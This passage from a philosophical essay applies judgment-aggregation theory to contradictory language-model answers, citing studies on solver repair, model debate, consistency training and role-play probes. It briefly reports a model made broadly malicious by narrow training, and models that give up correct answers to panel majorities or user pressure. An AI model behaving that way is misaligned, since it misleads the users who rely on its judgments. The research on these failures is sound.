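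Nehring considers this a serious fault when people decide about their own interests, but not when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. Personas have no interests to protect, so their agreement on a conclusion matters only as evidence that it is right.

### Accepting only what has very high support

A group can also require a large majority before it accepts a proposition. Let *k* be the number of propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. If each proposition needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the weight to be accepted, the accepted propositions are always consistent.

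1. Suppose the group accepted an inconsistent set. Removing propositions one at a time would leave a minimally inconsistent set of *m* propositions, where *m* is at most *k*.
2. Each of these has more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the weight, so the personas who don't accept it have less than 1/*k*.
3. The personas who fail to accept at least one of the *m* propositions therefore have less than *m*/*k* of the weight in total, which is at most 1.
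4. Some persona must then accept all *m* propositions. But these cannot all be true, and every persona is consistent, so this is impossible.

For *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", *k* is 3, so the threshold is two thirds. Support must exceed this threshold because every proposition in an inconsistent set can have exactly two-thirds support, as in the earlier case of three equal groups. The proof also works for any coherent probabilities, whether or not they come from personas, because a proposition with a probability above (*k* − 1)/*k* has a probability below 1/*k* of being false.

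Under this rule, the group often has no judgment. In the lottery with a thousand tickets, the inconsistent set contains a claim for each ticket that it will lose, plus the claim that one ticket will win. These 1,001 claims make the threshold 1,000/1,001, slightly more than the 0.999 probability that a given ticket will lose. Someone who followed the rule would therefore believe that one ticket will win but would not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

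The group may also fail to draw obvious conclusions. Suppose personas with 0.6 of the weight accept both *p* and *q*, personas with another 0.2 accept only *p*, and those with the last 0.2 accept only *q*. Then *p* and *q* each have 0.8 and pass, but "*p* and *q*" has only 0.6 and fails. List reports that if we also require the group to accept whatever follows from its judgments, then on sufficiently connected agendas the only remaining rules that judge each proposition separately and respect unanimity are oligarchies.

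A developer could apply this method by having a model answer only when nearly all of its samples agree. But users of a chat program can ask about arbitrarily large sets of connected claims, so no threshold below 1 guarantees consistent answers. The proof also assumes that the personas' weights stay the same between questions. If the wording of a question shifts them enough, a proposition and its negation could each get 0.9 of the weight in separate conversations.

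### Choosing the nearest consistent set

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when combining databases that contradict one another. Their solution, called belief merging, is to choose the consistent result closest to the sources. A common measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ. The table shows each persona's distance from the four consistent sets of answers to *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*".

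| Answers | Economist (0.30) | Critic (0.36) | Supporter (0.34) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.40 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.28 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.32 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |

The critic's set has the lowest total, so the rule changes the answer about poverty from yes to no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* works through the contract case, where the three judges have equal votes and their sets tie for first place. The court then needs a way to break the tie.

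The choice of distance can decide the result. Duddy and Piggins object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. The economist and the critic differ about *q* and about "*p* and *q*", but the second difference follows from the first. They prefer to count the fewest logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. By that measure, the economist and the critic are one change apart, and the economist's set comes first, with a total distance of 0.70 against 0.98 for the critic's.

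Distance-based rules also give up independence. Suppose that critics with a combined weight of 0.06 stop believing that minimum wages cost jobs and accept neither claim. Support for *p* falls from 0.66 to 0.60, while support for *q* stays at 0.64 and support for "*p* and *q*" at 0.30. The supporter's set is now the nearest consistent set by Hamming distance, so the verdict on poverty changes from no to yes, although nobody has changed their mind about poverty.

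### Solvers that correct a model's answers

Since 2021, researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *BeliefBank* (2021) stores a model's answers along with rules that connect them. Changing an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, so if the model is 90% confident that a poodle is a dog, changing that answer adds 0.9. Breaking a rule also adds a penalty. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then finds the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

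Later systems differ mainly in where they get the connections between answers. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) has the model generate a tree of explanations for and against an answer, and *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses a second model to judge whether answers are consistent with each other. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) also discards any connections that still conflict with the corrected beliefs. Its result is always consistent, but partly because it drops some of the connections that revealed the conflict.

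Salla and colleagues tested a recent system on 390 invented cases, such as scheduling problems and questions about who has access to what. In each case, a model classified several connected statements as following from the facts, contradicting them or being left open by them. The system translated each answer into logic, and a solver checked whether it was compatible with the facts and the earlier answers. If it wasn't, the solver identified the conflicting answers, and the model revised its latest answer or, if necessary, withdrew earlier ones. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

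| Method | Correct answers | Consistent sets of answers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Most frequent of 20 answers to each question | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Taking the most frequent answer improved accuracy but left more than a third of the sets inconsistent, as expected when each question is voted on separately. Repair raised consistency to 88–94% in all five models that Salla and colleagues tested in depth. A system could score well on this measure by answering that every question is open, but the share of such answers barely changed.

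These contradictions are probably mistakes in reasoning, because the facts of each case settle which answers are right. The study therefore shows that solvers can remove contradictions, but not that they can reconcile personas with different opinions. The solver also depends on correct translations into logic. In the study, 91 to 95% were correct, depending on the type of case. On open questions such as minimum wages, someone would first have to decide which claims conflict.

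Finding the nearest consistent set can take a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and no known method is fast in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative that takes less computation, the average-voter rule, which selects the individual's set of answers that is closest to the rest. For a language model, this would mean asking all the questions in one conversation, repeating that conversation many times and keeping the set of answers closest to the others. The result would be consistent as long as the model was consistent within each conversation.

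### Deliberation

People who disagree can also talk before they vote, and if they reached agreement, there would be nothing left to aggregate. But *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments* (List 2007) shows that discussion can run into the same difficulties as voting. In the contract case, if every judge adopts the majority view on each proposition, all three end up with the majority's contradictory judgments.

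List proves a more general result for agendas with enough logical connections: nobody can ever change their mind through discussion if the discussion meets certain conditions. It must work for every profile and leave everyone with consistent and complete judgments. If people agree on everything beforehand, they must still agree afterwards. Each person's initial views must affect their own final views in at least some cases. Finally, people's final views on each proposition must depend only on the initial views about that proposition.

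The proof covers one participant at a time. Their final judgment set depends on everyone's initial sets, so it is the output of an aggregation rule. An earlier theorem implies that this rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the final set always matches one particular person's initial set. That person must be the participant, because otherwise the participant's own initial views would never matter. List concludes that useful deliberation has to consider connected propositions together. For a language model, this suggests discussing linked questions in one conversation rather than one by one.

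Deliberation can help even if it doesn't produce agreement. Suppose the supporter of minimum wages comes to doubt that they reduce poverty and accepts neither claim, while the others keep their views. We can then place the personas in a line.

| | Economist (0.30) | Critic (0.36) | Former supporter (0.34) | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | yes | yes | no | 0.66 |
| *q* | yes | no | no | 0.30 |
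| *p* and *q* | yes | no | no | 0.30 |

The personas can be placed in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List calls this unidimensional alignment. The majority on any question starts at one end of the line, so it includes the persona in the middle, here the critic. The majority therefore always agrees with the critic, and its answers are consistent because the critic's are.

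List reports some evidence that discussion has this effect on people. In a study of deliberative polls, groups of 150 to 350 randomly chosen people ranked policy options before and after discussing them. Afterwards, their rankings came closer to fitting a single order of the options, such as left-wing to right-wing, in which each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If everyone's rankings fit such an order, majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

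Post-training and activation capping narrow the range of views more directly by favouring the Assistant persona. All these methods relax universal domain, because they avoid inconsistency only when a group's views are similar enough or suitably aligned.

### Debate between models

It is less clear whether discussion would also improve a language model's judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Humans and weaker models judged which claim was true before and after reading the debate. The table shows the share of correct judgments. The models in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

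| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma 3 4B and the human participants were statistically significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which started with far more correct answers and had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues told half of the model judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, the models started at about 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by 7 and 10 percentage points, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not change significantly. The study's title is therefore a little too strong.

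Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss the debates they had read. Some panels consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, which is close to a discussion among personas in one network. When these panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most judges were assigned the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

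The judges tended to give in to the majority. When they did not have to reach consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When they did have to, the figures were 54% and 5%. More agreement did not mean more accuracy, because even without a need for consensus, minority judges assigned true beliefs gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while those assigned false beliefs adopted a correct one only 18% of the time.

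Panels of seven judges that drew on five models did better, rising from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. The judges in these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from using different models. If most of it did, a discussion among personas in one model would help less, because the personas share its knowledge and mistakes.

Voting without discussion worked at least as well for people. Their group verdicts after a debate were right 62.5% of the time by simple majority and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate left individual accuracy almost unchanged, at about 62%. But the panels judged one claim at a time, so the study does not show whether debate makes answers to linked questions consistent.

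### Training for consistency

The remedies described so far adjust a model's answers, but developers can also try to make the model itself more consistent. Betz and Richardson trained models on conclusions the models had drawn from their own beliefs, and Akyürek and colleagues did something similar in ordinary language. Both methods reward answers that fit together logically.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded good arguments instead, hoping a model that argues well would also judge well. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature and used a solver to check that the two duties in each could not both be met. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded those it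 preferred. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The researchers tested the model on other moral questions before and after training. They also tested the original model with four carefully chosen examples in its context.

| Measure | Original model | After training | With four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
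| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training made the model more decisive. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, hedged less and was less affected by the order of the options. But in 44% of conflicts, it still sided with whichever party told the story, so it gave contradictory verdicts on the same conflict. Training barely changed this inconsistency. It also made the model more sensitive to order when comparing arguments by people. The model's preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

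If a mixture of personas produces the model's judgments, training may have favoured decisive personas while still letting the user's account influence which persona answers. The results don't establish this, since a single persona could also be decisive and easily influenced. The researchers trained only one size of model, with one run for each version of the method, and did not test whether the model's judgments on linked propositions were consistent.

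### Why consistency is not truth

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But removing the contradiction can make the answers less accurate overall, because a procedure that only compares them can't identify which are wrong. The table uses the economist, the critic and the supporter again, with their original weights, and shows how many of their three answers would be right in two possible situations.

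| Procedure | Answers | If minimum wages do both | If they only cost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate majority votes | yes, yes, no | 2 right | 2 right |
| Premises first | yes, yes, yes | 3 right | 1 right |
| Nearest consistent set (Hamming distance) | yes, no, no | 1 right | 3 right |

Each consistent procedure is completely right in one situation and mostly wrong in the other, while the inconsistent answers are mostly right in both. Which procedure to use depends on what minimum wages do, and we can't tell that from the personas' views and weights because they are the same in both situations.

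## Whether the judgments belong to the model, a persona or the group

Whether a language model's contradictory answers are a fault depends partly on whose judgments they express. Contradictory judgments are a mistake if one person holds them, but may only be a disagreement if they come from two people. The question of whose judgment is being expressed also arises when a court or a company announces a view, and the discursive dilemma has shaped how philosophers answer it.

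### Groups with judgments of their own

A claim about what a group believes is often shorthand for a claim about its members. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought it always was. For example, he took the statement that the working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions to mean that all or most workers are determined to resist them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a similar position in debates about collective guilt, that a collective has only the aggregated agency of its members.

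Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that this cannot be right for groups that pursue a purpose over time.

1. To pursue a purpose, a group has to make judgments about its opportunities and the best means.
2. Over time, it builds up a record of these judgments.
3. The record limits what the group can consistently judge about new questions.
4. If members vote on each new question separately, the result may conflict with the record, even if every member is consistent.
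5. A group with conflicting judgments cannot pursue its purpose effectively, and its members and outsiders will stop taking it seriously.
6. The group must therefore be prepared to overrule a majority of its members on some questions.

The political party that has promised tax cuts and more defense spending could also restore consistency by dropping one of its promises. Pettit accepts that it may do this occasionally. But if it revised its past commitments whenever they conflicted with the latest vote, nobody could rely on it.

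A group's intentions can then differ from those of all its members. When the three workers decide by voting on the premises, their chair can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise while no worker intends to. Pettit doesn't find this mysterious, because the members' votes and the procedure still determine all the group's judgments. List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that, given the impossibility theorems, a group's view on one proposition generally depends on its members' views on other propositions too, so we can't replace it with a summary of their views on that one alone.

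Pettit doesn't think every collection of people has to be consistent. If polls show separate majorities for lower taxes, more defense spending and more spending on everything else, he thinks we have no reason to criticize the population. Each person may be consistent, and nobody has undertaken to make the majority views fit together. A party that announced the same three policies would deserve criticism, because it stands by its announcements and others can hold it to them. For Pettit, this makes the party a person, though one "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

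Scholars disagree about which groups the standard applies to. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) discuss what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called integrity, the ideal that a political community's choices should be as constant and coherent as one person's. List and Pettit, in *On the many as one*, reply that nobody expects this of the buyers and sellers in a market, and ask whether we should expect it of legislatures and courts.

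### What carries over to a language model

A base model resembles the polled population, because its continuations of different texts don't have to serve a common purpose. A model that works on a software project for several days is more like the party. Suppose it decides that the program needs a certain library, that this library needs a new database, and that the program will keep its old database. Later steps of its work will then undo earlier ones. Pettit's argument applies here whether or not the model has a mind. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that models increasingly act on people's behalf, so what they believe may affect what they do.

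An ordinary chat program falls between the two. Within a conversation, it can consult the record of its earlier answers. Unless the program has some form of memory, separate conversations share no such record, so the second step of the argument fails.

Personas also differ from the members of a group. The three workers exist apart from their company and have opinions whether or not anyone asks for them, while a persona is only something that a network can reproduce. List also notes that designers and operators only influence an AI system causally, whereas human members make up a group. List therefore acknowledges that no impossibility result shows that an AI system's agency is irreducible to human agency, but thinks none is needed because the system's attitudes do not consist of human attitudes.

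This is also true of the people who wrote the training text. If a judge changes their vote, the court's verdict may change, but if an economist changes their mind about minimum wages, a model that has already learned from their articles stays the same. Personas are closer to members of the group. In an ideal mixture, their judgments and weights, together with the decoding method, fully determine the model's answers.

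The theorem's reasoning therefore applies to such a mixture, because the proof concerns functions that turn several judgment sets into one, whether those sets belong to judges or to simulated characters.

The reasons for wanting the theorem's conditions apply less well to personas. List and Pettit defend anonymity because it treats people even-handedly, but as far as anyone knows, a persona loses nothing when its views count for less. They also suggest that a human group could let one member settle contradictions, subject to appeal, much as shareholders can revolt against a company's directors. A developer could give the Assistant persona this power without letting the critic or the supporter of minimum wages appeal.

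Many views are still worth taking into account, since authors who make different mistakes can correct one another. People who hold a minority view may also object if a program that millions consult never mentions it. But their complaint is about their influence on public debate, and a developer could address it by having the Assistant describe the disagreement accurately, without giving every persona an equal vote on every answer.

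Personas also can't consent to a procedure as members of a group can. According to Pettit, members can endorse a procedure by voting for it, or by accepting it when they could leave or object. They can't vote on every procedure, because each vote would need a procedure of its own. A persona can't vote on how a program combines its judgments with those of other personas, and it can't leave. Personas are also unaffected by the result, whereas the workers could lose their pay rise.

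### The character in the conversation

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *What's it like to be a chat?* that beliefs can belong to the character a user talks to, as distinct from the model. They start with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. If Roberta is kind, her own beliefs and wishes are a poor guide to what the queen will do next. Predicting the queen's actions from the activity in both players' brains would be too complicated to be practical. Treating the queen as someone with her own beliefs and desires is a much better way to predict her behavior.

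Keeling and Street follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considers a pattern real if it allows a more efficient description than a complete list of the physical details. By this standard, the queen and her beliefs are real. Callum helps sustain her because his expectations of her limit what Roberta can make her do. Keeling and Street argue that a user and a language model together sustain the character in a chat in the same way.

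The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this character is an illusion. One step of a conversation may run in a data center in Vancouver and the next in one in Virginia, so no single thing takes part throughout. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Reading a transcript of the last appointment doesn't turn the new doctor into the previous one. Keeling and Street reply that copies of a model, unlike two doctors, are exact duplicates. They think a character could even survive a switch to a different model. If Roberta left the game and a language model took over with the transcript and the queen's character sheet, the queen would go on scolding the bard.

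The main weakness of this view is that it makes having a mind depend on how well we can predict something by treating it as if it had one. Keeling and Street acknowledge this objection but set the dispute aside. List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. In List's view, an agent must actually have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. In a chat, the most obvious place to look for such states is the network, which would favor attributing the beliefs to the model.

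It is also unclear how many judgments a character has. Suppose a user asks the queen about taxes for the first time, and two copies of the conversation give opposite answers. Before the question, she had no settled opinion on taxes from which anyone could have predicted her reply. Keeling and Street count a character's ability to surprise us in its favor, and contrast such characters with Frodo Baggins, whose actions Tolkien has already fixed. But when a character's answers are not fixed in advance, it is harder to say what the character believes about questions nobody has asked.

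### The model behind the characters

The best evidence that judgments belong to the model is that its internal representation of the facts can stay much the same while it plays different characters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 personas from the past, including Charles Darwin. The researchers collected false statements that each persona would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible "ether" transmits light waves.

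Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model came to represent these statements as true. They used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had the model assert each statement, then challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the statement.

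The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is for a version that became broadly malicious after narrow training. The shift in that row is for falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, and the other two figures cover a wider range of statements.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the statement | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
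| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Simply telling the model to be someone else also changed its answers but had little effect on how it represented the facts, even though it gave the persona's identity as its own in every test. The model seems to resemble an actor who can play Aristotle and deny that the Earth orbits the Sun while still believing that it does.

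Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The statements they used are also about questions that are now settled. A network could have a single representation of whether the ether exists and still have no single view about minimum wages, on which its training text is divided.

Other philosophers object that a model's behavior varies too much for it to have beliefs of its own. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. Goldstein and Lederman think that attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't predict its behavior well enough. One reply is that an actor's lines vary just as much. That reply works for prompted characters, whose views barely affect the probe,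 but less well for characters that developers instil through long training. In the table, deeper character training moved the probe more than twice as far as ordinary training. Developers train the Assistant more thoroughly than any other character, so the Assistant's judgments may largely be the model's as well.

Beckmann and Butlin consider three intermediate candidates more promising than the model as a whole. The first is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The second is a persona within one such instance, and the third is a persona of the model that can recur across conversations. On the third view, the Assistant could be the same subject for every user.

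### Whether there are any beliefs

Perhaps the answers express nobody's beliefs. Pettit's account supports this suspicion, because he thinks only a system with a certain rational unity has beliefs. Such a system must tend to give up a belief when it meets evidence against it. If it believes *p* and learns that *p* implies *q*, it must tend either to accept *q* or to revise its belief in *p* or in the implication. A model that changes its verdict when someone adds a double negation, or affirms that the Earth is flat after a little pressure, seems to fail this test.

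Pettit requires rational unity only within feasible limits and under favorable conditions. People, like language models, misread double negations and give in to pressure, and we don't conclude that they believe nothing. If a model's answers vary widely on a particular question, such as where Denver ranks among US cities by population, that is a good reason to deny that it has a view on that question, but a weaker reason to deny that it believes Paris is in France.

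*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's responses can be consistent with one another in the way a believer's would be. The study draws on a theory from cognitive behavioral therapy that core beliefs about oneself, such as being worthless, organize a person's reactions. The researchers trained ten open-weight models only on brief reactions that stem from one such belief. The models' answers moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief on every part of a clinical questionnaire that the training had not covered. A more negative or positive tone and similar wording did not fully explain the shift.

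This counts against the idea that a model learns each response separately, but it does not establish the unity that Pettit requires. Responses can share a theme and still contradict each other, as when someone who feels worthless says inconsistent things about themselves.

Birch's doubts about the character in a chat could also support the view that there is no believer. He argues that successive steps in a conversation share little besides the transcript and similar networks, which isn't enough for them to belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries much more than text from one step to the next. After 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions when it predicts the next token, and each link carries 128 numbers. But the same model can recompute all these numbers from the transcript, so they add less than their quantity suggests to the connections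 Birch already acknowledges.

### Who has to be consistent

Suppose a chat program gives a user two answers that cannot both be true, and the difference is not due to a justified change of mind. The table shows how each view classifies the contradiction.

| Whose judgments they are | Assistant, same conversation | Assistant, separate conversations | Assistant and a role-played character |
|---|---|---|---|
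| The character in one conversation | inconsistency | disagreement | disagreement |
| The Assistant across conversations | inconsistency | inconsistency | disagreement |
| The model | inconsistency | inconsistency | inconsistency, unless one answer is pretense |
| Nobody's | unreliable output | unreliable output | unreliable output |

If each of the three conversations in the minimum wage example has its own character, the answers yes, yes and no are like those of three people in an opinion poll, and none of the characters needs to have made a mistake in reasoning. If the model itself holds the judgments, it has accepted two claims and denied that both are true, which is irrational.

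The model view has to make an exception for pretense, since an actor's lines don't contradict the actor's beliefs. The probes Sturgeon and colleagues used could help identify pretense. If the network represents a statement as false both when the Assistant denies it and when Aristotle affirms it, only the words conflict.

These views also affect the argument that a mixture of consistent personas produces an inconsistent model. If only the personas have judgments, there is no overall set of judgments that could be inconsistent. If only the model has judgments, the personas are roles with no judgments for a group to combine. A literal comparison with a court needs judgments at both levels, as when Pettit attributes beliefs to the workers and to their company. Someone who doubts that both levels have judgments can still use the theorem to predict patterns of answers, but its conclusion then describes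 a program's output and doesn't imply that anyone is irrational.

Users have reason to want consistent answers whether the judgments belong to the model, a persona or the group. If a thermometer shows 15 degrees and then 20 in a room whose temperature hasn't changed, at least one reading is wrong, even though the thermometer has no beliefs. Likewise, when two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and someone deciding whether to support a higher minimum wage still needs to know which to trust.

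Who should fix inconsistent answers depends on who can detect them. Without shared memory, a program can check new answers against earlier ones only within a conversation, so people who want consistency across conversations have to demand it from the developer, who can put linked questions to the model and compare the answers. List argues that people bear responsibility for what an AI system does only if they knowingly operated it, authorized its use or helped to design it, and developers usually meet at least one of these conditions. Developers also offer all the conversations under a single name, as a party does with its announcements, which gives users a reason to expect consistent answers.
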